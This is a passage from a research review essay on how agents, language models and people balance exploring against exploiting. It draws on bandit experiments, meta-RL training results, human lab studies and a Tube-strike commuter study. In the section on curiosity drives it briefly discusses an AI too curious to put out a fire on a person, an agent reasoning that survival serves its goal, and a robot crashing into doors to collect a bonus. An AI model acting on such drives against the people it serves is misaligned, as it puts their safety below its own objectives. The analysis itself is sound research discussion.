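where the integral runs from 1/2 to 1. So a greedy agent with enough pulls will try a second machine 69% of the time, simply because the first one has disappointed it. The earlier example with two machines was harder for a greedy agent because the known machine paid 0.6, more than it expected from the unknown one.

An agent gets less help of this kind in the grid. It can still search for the goal within an attempt, because training credited its moves with rewards that came later in the same attempt. But it has no reason to spend one attempt looking for a shorter route to use in the next.

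The agents did learn from payoffs alone when it was worth trying something new, but the data they learned from already contained plenty of exploration. Rentschler and Roberts trained them on records of uniformly random actions, so the agents never had to find the rewards for themselves. Before each test, the researchers filled the agent's memory with more records of random actions.

Random actions find the goal often enough on a grid of 16 squares, but they would hardly ever reach the end of a long corridor. Even on the small grid, some agents never found the goal, and others found it early by luck and stopped exploring. Rentschler and Roberts advise designers to concentrate on memory and recurring tasks instead of more elaborate bonuses. This advice seems good where random behaviour already turns up some rewards, but their experiment doesn't test it where rewards are very rare.

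### A bonus for an agent that already seeks information

In an older experiment, Lee, Hou and colleagues (2020, *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization*) tested how an exploration bonus affects an agent that has learned to gather information without one. They trained simulated robots that did not know which of several possible worlds they were in. In one task, a robot had to get through a wall with four doors, each open with probability 1/2. It could check the doors with a sensor that worked better at close range, or find out about a door by crashing into it, which carried a larger penalty than using the sensor.

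Their method starts with a set of experts. Each expert assumes it knows which world the robot is in and recommends the best action for that world, so none of them recommends using the sensor. The program weighs their advice by its current beliefs and learns a correction that raises the robot's total reward, which includes nothing for gathering information. With this correction, the robot learned to drive up to the wall, use the sensor once or twice where it was most accurate, and go through the nearest open door.

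Lee and colleagues then added a bonus equal to how much the robot expected its beliefs to change, multiplied by 0, 10 or 100. At the start of the door task, there are 16 equally likely combinations of open and closed doors. Crashing into a door rules out eight of them and doubles the probability of the other eight. Each probability changes by 1/16, so the changes add up to 16 × 1/16 = 1. With a multiplier of 100, a first crash would earn a bonus of 100. The robot crashed more often because the bonus was larger than the penalty.

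Two other learning methods, which had no experts to advise them, couldn't learn the door task or two mazes without a bonus. With a bonus, they learned to use the sensor but made little further progress. One of these methods considered only the most likely world, but the other used the full set of probabilities, so tracking beliefs was not enough to learn the task. The robot with experts had a much better starting point, which helped it more than a bonus helped the others.

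### Language models that settle too early

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models explore without further training. In each of 50 rounds, a model gave an arithmetic question to one of two assistants. One answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The model could see how often it had used each assistant and how well each had done.

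The experiment had 30 runs for each of three models, GPT-4, GPT-5 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In most runs, the model settled on one assistant within the first few rounds, so it used the better one either nearly every time or hardly ever. The upper-confidence rule, which adds a bonus for options it has tried less, usually favoured the better assistant.

A model that explores well can still end up with the worse assistant. Even if it used each assistant 25 times, the worse one would have more correct answers about 20% of the time. Committing quickly is better evidence of poor exploration, because a few answers give almost no information about a difference of ten percentage points in accuracy.

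Telling the model to explore is one possible remedy. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared instructions that mentioned exploration with instructions that left the model to work out the need for it, and found that models often committed early to worse arms without a direct instruction. But an instruction may not be enough in harder tasks. When Choi and colleagues had several models consult one another on problems, asking each model to balance exploration and exploitation often worked less well than picking a partner at random. Using an upper-confidence rule to pick the partner improved the results.

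In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three search tasks with attractive but poor solutions. In the first, a model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by checking its height at one point at a time. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high. In the second, the model searches a tree of rewards in which some branches start high and soon level off, while better branches start low and keep rising. In the third, it sets 15 switches to satisfy as many of 120 hidden conditions as possible. Eighty of these are copies of one condition, which requires four switches to be set correctly.

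For each task, they compared the models with a short program that explores first and then concentrates on what looks best. On the curve, for example, it spreads 80% of its questions over the whole range and uses the rest near the highest point found so far. The table gives scores for 48 questions, as a fraction of the best possible score.

| | Curve | Tree | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run of 48 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
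| GPT-5, best of four runs of 12 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one run of 48 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of four runs of 12 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Short program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

In the failed runs examined, Qwen2.5-7B tried a few places on the curve and then kept testing points near a low hill. In the switch task, it changed only a few switches at a time. A random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of satisfying the condition with 80 copies, so 24 random settings would include at least one success 79% of the time. Small changes to a bad guess reveal little about how to satisfy that condition.

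Splitting the questions among separate runs often helped these models because a run that commits early gains little from extra questions. Suppose a run finds a good solution 15% of the time with 12 questions and only 20% of the time with 48. Four separate 12-question runs then have about a 48% chance (1 − 0.85⁴) of finding at least one. Splitting can't improve on the best possible single run, though, because that run could ask all the same questions.

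Regular summaries also helped. When the experimenters replaced the full record with a summary at six points in the run, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the curve rose from 0.33 to 0.62. The summaries included the gaps the model had not explored and a question about whether it was stuck near a low hill, so part of the gain probably came from these hints.

The short programs had an advantage because the experimenters who wrote them also designed the tasks. Spending 80% of the questions on a broad search would often be wasteful on curves without a narrow peak. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, although more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 0.77 on the curve with minimal reasoning and 0.58 with a medium amount. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

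### What ordinary training teaches about exploring

Training a language model on bandit problems might correct a tendency to explore too little. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems with five arms and 50 pulls, then tested it over 300 pulls. They rewarded some versions with the payoffs themselves and others for making the choice that the upper-confidence rule would have made.

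The last column of the table counts the runs in which the agent never chose the best arm again after about the halfway point.

| | Average payoff | Pulls of the best arm | Runs that abandoned the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 of 64 |
| Trained on payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 3 of 64 |
| Trained to match the upper-confidence rule | 1.05 | 85.7% | 6 of 64 |
| Upper-confidence rule | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3 of 64 |
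| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0 of 64 |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 of 64 |

Training clearly raised the average payoff, but it also made the model more likely to abandon the best arm permanently. The untrained model avoided that mistake largely because it kept exploring. It chose the arm with the highest average so far in only 65% of pulls, which is too much exploration for a problem of this length.

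The model that learned to match the upper-confidence rule usually wrote out a faulty version of the formula. In that version, an arm's bonus depended only on how often the agent had pulled that arm. The bonus did not grow while the agent pulled other arms, so an abandoned arm's score never rose.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training encourages short-sighted behaviour. But the counts are small, and the difference between three runs and six could easily be due to chance. The training problems also lasted only 50 pulls. With so few pulls, it can be right to drop a doubtful arm, and a program that learns from payoffs cannot know that its next problem will be six times as long.

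Training on longer tasks can discourage exploration as well. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put language models into simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games, and gave them up to 100 steps to look around without any task. They scored each model by how much of a checklist of places, objects and possible actions it discovered. Models trained to complete tasks often stopped early or kept returning to a few familiar things.

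*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Developers usually train agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible, so the agents miss much of their surroundings. Missing these details limited their understanding more than any difficulty in recalling what they had seen.

Ye and colleagues' remedy was to alternate ordinary training with exploration runs, in which the model was rewarded for the share of the checklist it covered. The resulting models explored more widely, and they did better at tasks when they could look around first. This exploration reward applied only in those runs, so it never competed with success at a task.

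### Training across several attempts

Another remedy leaves the reward unchanged but trains the agent over a longer time horizon. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on groups of three attempts at the same task. If an attempt failed, the model wrote a note about what went wrong and tried again from the same starting position. Training gave each attempt credit for success in later ones, with a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt. For comparison, they trained the same model in the ordinary way on an equal number of independent attempts.

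The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version solved within one, two or three attempts. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Webshop is a simulated online shop.

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Independent attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Linked attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Independent attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
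| Minesweeper | Linked attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Independent attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | Linked attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

Minesweeper shows the trade most clearly. The model trained on linked attempts succeeded less often at first but much more often by the third attempt. If a success on the first attempt counts as 1, on the second as 0.6 and on the third as 0.36, its results are worth

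0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080 = 0.604,

compared with 0.538 for ordinary training. With a discount factor below about 0.36, ordinary training would have given the better result. This is the same kind of choice as giving up a pull of the known slot machine to test the unknown one, and the model learned to make it from success alone.

In Sokoban the whole puzzle is visible from the start, so the gain must have come from the model learning from its mistakes rather than discovering hidden facts. The written notes were essential to this. With the record of its earlier attempts but no notes, the model solved 34.8% of the Sokoban puzzles, fewer than after ordinary training. In Minesweeper, where a failed attempt can reveal where a mine is, it still solved 69.5% without notes.

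Jiang and colleagues also found that the benefits carried over to new tasks. In a simulated household, they trained models on some chores and tested them on others. Success at cooling an object and putting it away rose from 58.1% with ordinary training to 81.0%, and success at finding and placing two objects rose from 36.0% to 50.2%. The method took about twice as long to train, because the model had to make its attempts one after another. Giving later attempts more weight did not always help. A discount factor of 0.9 worked best for Minesweeper, but 0.6 was better for two other tasks.

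In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each answer the model reflects on its work and tries again, but during testing it isn't told whether the answer was right. Averaged over seven question sets, accuracy was 46.0% for a larger model, up from 42.1% with ordinary training, and 41.4% for a smaller one, up from 34.7%.

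They also removed the credit that early attempts got for later success, much as Rentschler and Roberts had done. The larger model's accuracy fell from 46.0% to 43.8%, so a good part of the gain depended on that credit. In another variation, training counted only whether attempts after the first two succeeded. This raised accuracy from 41.3% to 43.2% on a separate set of questions that required longer searches, but lowered it on the seven easier sets. Not requiring early attempts to succeed seems to help only when there is enough left to find.

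### Whether a mind needs a drive to be curious

People who argue about minds in general are often thinking of these learning programs. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares compares curiosity with the instinct for survival. An agent can stay out of the road without fearing death, because it can work out that it won't be able to fetch the coffee if a truck hits it. In the same way, it can investigate whatever surprises it because a better understanding will improve its plans.

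The experiments support Soares's view of how such agents behave. The Minesweeper model gave up some early successes to do better later, and the robot learned to use its sensor, although neither received any reward for novelty. The experiments provide less evidence about what such an agent ends up caring about. Training might have given the Minesweeper model a habit of trying new things that persists even where it is useless, much as evolution seems to have done with people. An experimenter could test for this by telling the model that it has only one attempt and checking whether it still sacrifices early success.

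In a comment on Soares's essay, Gwern, who writes about machine learning, expects curiosity to emerge only if the environment contains new things to learn and is predictable enough for learning them to be useful. The agent also needs a memory, some way to use what it learns, and a life long enough to benefit from it. Rentschler and Roberts's results on memory and task length fit this account well. Their slot-machine agents trained without credit for later pulls are harder to reconcile with it, because they tried different machines even though training never rewarded them for gathering information. Their exploration may have been an accidental result of greedy choice.

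Gwern also argues that exploration need not come from the individual agent. Copies of a program can pool their experience or learn from records of people's mistakes. Each copy could even stick to one theory of the world while the population learns from which copies succeed. This would be Thompson sampling spread over many agents, none of which would look curious. JafariRaviz and colleagues' parallel runs work a little like this, since each run may settle too early but the best of four is often good. The argument is strongest for programs that are easy to copy and do little harm when they fail, because it relies on some copies being badly wrong.

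The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, however, thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential early in training for a program that has to learn from rewards in a complex environment. Byrnes points to the exploration bonuses that programmers have used for the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Once the program is capable enough, it could seek information as a means to an end, as a person might read a boring book to learn how to do something. Programmers might then be able to turn the drive off without making the program less capable.

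The two methods that could not learn the robot tasks without a bonus support this view. The successes of Rentschler and Roberts and of Jiang and colleagues hardly count against it, because their agents began as language models that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, and so were past the stage that worries Byrnes.

But "essential" is probably too strong. Expert advice helped the robots more than a bonus did, and random actions provided enough variety in the small grid. In Montezuma's Revenge, the benefit of a bonus depended on the learning algorithm. A program that knows very little needs varied experience, and a curiosity drive is one way to provide it.

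Byrnes also thinks the drive is dangerous if it lasts. An AI that cared about a person's welfare but was curious about how people behave when on fire might hesitate to put the fire out. The robot that crashed into doors to collect its information bonus had a milder form of the same conflict, and it had already learned to find an open door without the bonus.

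## Experiments with people, and a natural experiment on commuters

People are not coherent maximisers, since many have preferences about lotteries, like those Allais described, that don't fit any utility function. But experiments on people can show whether a real decision-maker acts as if it added a bonus to little-known options. Records of people's behaviour can also show whether local equilibria occur outside mathematical models.

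### Exploring on purpose and by chance

*Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people explore because the information will be useful later, by varying how many choices they had left. In its "Horizon task", people had one free choice between two machines in some games and six in others. When they had only one, there was no later choice in which to use what they learned.

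Before the free choices, the experimenters tell each person which machine to play on four trials. In some games, the person tries one machine once and the other three times. Directed exploration is how much more often people choose the less-tried machine when more choices remain. In other games, the person tries each machine twice, so neither offers more information. Here, random exploration is how much more often people choose the machine with the lower average when more choices remain.

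Wilson and colleagues found that both kinds of exploration increased when people had six choices. People therefore seem to use something like both an exploration bonus and Thompson sampling. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) describes random exploration as noise that is added to each option's value and that people can increase when exploring is more useful.

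The two kinds of exploration also seem to be separate processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* (2017) found that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (2020) found a similar division. We would expect discounting and directed exploration to be linked if people explore to gain later rewards, though a correlation is weak evidence for that.

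The difference between short and long games is better evidence that some human curiosity is instrumental. Someone who merely enjoyed uncertainty would choose the less-tried machine equally often in both. But the size of a person's bonus is hard to interpret, because it depends on a prior that the experimenter doesn't know.

Suppose the less-tried machine paid 40 points on its one trial and the other averaged 45 over three. Someone who chooses the less-tried machine seems to be adding a bonus of at least 5 points, but their initial expectations could also explain the choice. If they started out expecting machines to average 60, and gave that expectation as much weight as one trial, their estimates would be (40 + 60)/2 = 50 for the less-tried machine and (3 × 45 + 60)/4 = 48.75 for the other, so they would prefer the less-tried machine without any bonus. Someone who started out expecting 30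 would have estimates of 35 and 41.25, and would seem to dislike uncertainty.

Comparing short games with long ones removes this effect, since the same prior applies to both. But the value of information also depends on the prior, because someone who thinks machines vary widely has more to gain from a trial. If a person's choices in long games fit a bonus of 5 points, the person may be using a crude rule or may have correctly worked out the value of learning under their own prior.

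### How people compare with the optimal rule

Economists try to avoid this problem by telling people the prior. In *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, Hudja and Woods (2025) had 215 American college students draw tickets from two or three boxes. Each box held 1,000 tickets, and every possible number of winning tickets was equally likely. A winning ticket paid $0.50. Each student faced 30 such problems of about 25 draws each. The table gives the results for problems with exactly 25 draws, leaving out the first.

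| | Optimal rule | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes: chose a box with a lower expected payoff | 3% | 19% |
| Two boxes: chose the box that was really best | 80% | 70% |
| Three boxes: chose a box with a lower expected payoff | 6% | 30% |
| Three boxes: chose the box that was really best | 69% | 59% |

Many of the students' choices of a box with a lower expected payoff probably had little to do with seeking information, though if all of them count as exploring, the students seem to have explored far too much. Sometimes two boxes had the same expected payoff but one was less well known, for example when one had given one win and one loss and the other had given three of each. The optimal rule then picks the less-known box, except on the last draw. With two boxes, the students picked it less than 20% of the time when it wasn't the box they had just used.

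Hudja and Woods found that the strategies that best fitted 164 of the 215 students were biased towards the box the student had chosen last. These students often stayed with a box after it had become the worse choice, and also varied their choices partly at random. But in simulations of the students' strategies, reducing either the bias or the randomness on its own lowered average earnings.

Earlier experiments produced mixed results. *An experimental analysis of the bandit problem* (Banks, Olson and Porter, 1997) compared a problem in which the greedy choice is always right with one in which it never is. People's behavior differed between the two in the direction theory predicts, so they respond to the value of information.

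Meyer and Shi (1995), in *Sequential Choice Under Ambiguity*, gave people a problem much like the two slot machines, in which they repeatedly chose between an airline with a known chance of leaving on time and one with an unknown chance. People tried the unknown airline too little when it looked promising and too much when it didn't. An exploration bonus of the wrong size would not easily explain both errors, because it would push choices in only one direction. Random variation in people's choices could explain both, since it would sometimes lead them to skip an airline they should try and sometimes to try one they should avoid.

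Anderson (2001), in *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, found that people explored too little. They still did so when trials had no separate cost and the options were equally risky, so search costs and risk aversion could not be the main reasons. In a second experiment, people reported a Gittins index for each option. The results did not fit the idea that people are simply too tempted by immediate rewards, because the strength of this temptation would have had to change over time.

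The third experiment tested ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. Suppose someone has one pull left and can choose between a machine that pays out 50% of the time and one whose rate is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. Someone without this aversion values the uncertain machine at 0.6. If they could learn its rate before choosing, they would expect (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, so the information is worth 0.1. Suppose an ambiguity-averse person values an even chance of two rates at the square root of their product, which gives more weight to the lower rate. They value the uncertain machine at √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.52 and the choice after learning its rate at √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67. In this example, ambiguity aversion makes the uncertain machine less attractive but raises the value of learning its rate from 0.1 to 0.15.

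Anderson (2012) reported this pattern in a laboratory experiment. Participants' Gittins indexes were below the optimal values, but participants offered more than the optimal amount for direct information about an option's average payoff. This is good evidence against the simpler explanation that people don't care about information. Ambiguity aversion doesn't explain everything, though, because it predicts that people's errors should change with small changes in the mean and variance of the options, and Anderson found that the errors changed only with the number of choices left. Anderson thinks people also take mental shortcuts because the calculation is too hard for them.

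Hudja and Woods object that Anderson implied one distribution of payoffs to the participants but drew the payoffs from another. It is unfair to judge people against the optimal rule for one distribution when they have good reason to expect a different one.

### Novelty, surprise and information

Other researchers try to identify the internal reward that makes people explore. The candidates include novelty, surprise at unlikely events, and information gain.

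In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) list studies that support each of these three rewards, and others that support learning progress or a preference for places that leave many options open. They suggest that the results differ because the most useful reward depends on the environment. In their simulations, seeking information gain was usually the best way to discover every place and learn how the environment worked, while seeking novelty was best for visiting all places equally often. Agents that sought both did nearly as well as possible on all these measures. The simulations did not test which rewards people have.

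People also seem to combine several signals when deciding what to explore. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, let people move freely between environments with noisy but learnable patterns. People stayed longer where they were learning faster, and chose their next environment partly by how much they expected to learn there and partly by how new it looked.

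People don't always seek uncertainty, however. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, people explored decks of coloured cards on several tables, without payment, before a test that paid for correct answers. The ideal strategy was to choose the table where the next card would be most informative, but people sometimes approached uncertainty and sometimes avoided it.

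Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, studied people searching for money in a task with many steps. Participants explored too much, and novel parts of the environment attracted them even when exploring there didn't help. This looks like a novelty bonus, but in the model that fitted their behaviour, the influence of novelty depended on how optimistic they were about finding larger rewards. Someone who cared only about money but had a very optimistic prior might explore just as much.

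Intrinsic curiosity is easier to recognise when the information has no obvious use. Gruaz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. Knowing the secret probably wouldn't have improved any later choice enough to justify the risk.

### Commuters during a strike

London Underground workers went on strike on 5 and 6 February 2014, which forced some commuters to explore other routes because 171 of the 270 stations closed for at least part of the strike. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 people who travelled every working morning and had a usual pair of stations. If commuters had already found their best routes, they should have gone back to them when the stations reopened.

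The researchers compared how the behaviour of affected and other commuters changed over the same period, because people selected for their regular habits tend to look less regular later, even without a strike. The records didn't show where people changed trains, so the researchers used several definitions of "affected". The last column covers only commuters who had made the same journey every morning before the strike. Switchers in that column are those who made a different journey on 14 February.

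| Which commuters counted as affected | Extra fall in use of the usual journey | Extra share of switchers |
|---|---|---|
| Made a different journey during the strike | 5.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Usual first or last station closed | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Strike journey at least 20% longer or shorter | 2.1 points | 1.2 points |

Larcom and colleagues prefer the first definition, and their summary, *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015), puts the share who kept a new route at around one in 20. The second definition misses anyone who had to change route because a connecting station closed, so it probably understates the effect. The first may overstate it, because someone who started a new job that week would count as affected and then as a switcher. The true share could therefore be well below one in 20, though all three definitions show an effect.

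Affected commuters' journeys became about 1% shorter relative to other people's, an average saving of 20 seconds each way. This average includes people who went back to their old routes. If the whole gain went to the one in 20 who switched, each of them saved nearly seven minutes on a journey of about half an hour. Some of this saving may not be real, because the records exclude time spent walking to and from stations.

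Poor information seems to have kept some people on worse routes. The Underground map distorts distances, and affected commuters were generally more likely to switch routes if they used stations in areas with greater distortion. Some evidence also suggested that people on slower lines were more likely to switch. The map doesn't show the distortion or the speed of each line, but commuters can discover both by trying another route.

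The researchers considered whether exploring would have cost commuters more than it was worth. Using research on how commuting affects life satisfaction, they valued a saving of 40 seconds a day for four years at about £380. An optimal searcher would have refused to try a new route only if a one-day trial cost more than that, which seemed implausible. This works out at more than £30 per hour of commuting time, which is high. But even at £10 an hour, the saving would be worth more than £100, which is still a lot for one morning's inconvenience.

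The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the gain lasted four years. The records cover only six working mornings after the strike, so they can't show how many commuters kept their new routes for even a month. The strike added about 4.5 minutes to each affected journey, or 18 minutes over two days of travelling both ways. If the gain did last, a saving of 40 seconds a day would make up that time in 27 working days.

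Commuters probably didn't switch because they had formed a new habit. Habits usually take longer than two days to form, and many commuters kept experimenting after the strike. One commuter who normally travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf started from Elverson Road during the strike, then alternated between the two routes before settling on the new one.

The 2017 published version of Larcom and colleagues' study concludes that search costs alone are unlikely to explain why commuters had stayed on worse routes, though search costs combined with something else, such as mistaken beliefs, still could. The £380 figure assumes that commuters' expectations about other routes matched what the strike revealed, but the researchers acknowledge that commuters may have been too pessimistic. A Bayes-optimal commuter who was pessimistic enough would also have stayed on the old route, and wouldn't have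 discovered the mistake until the strike forced them to try another. The travel records don't include commuters' expectations, so we can't use them to distinguish commuters who ignored the value of information from those who estimated it using a bad prior.
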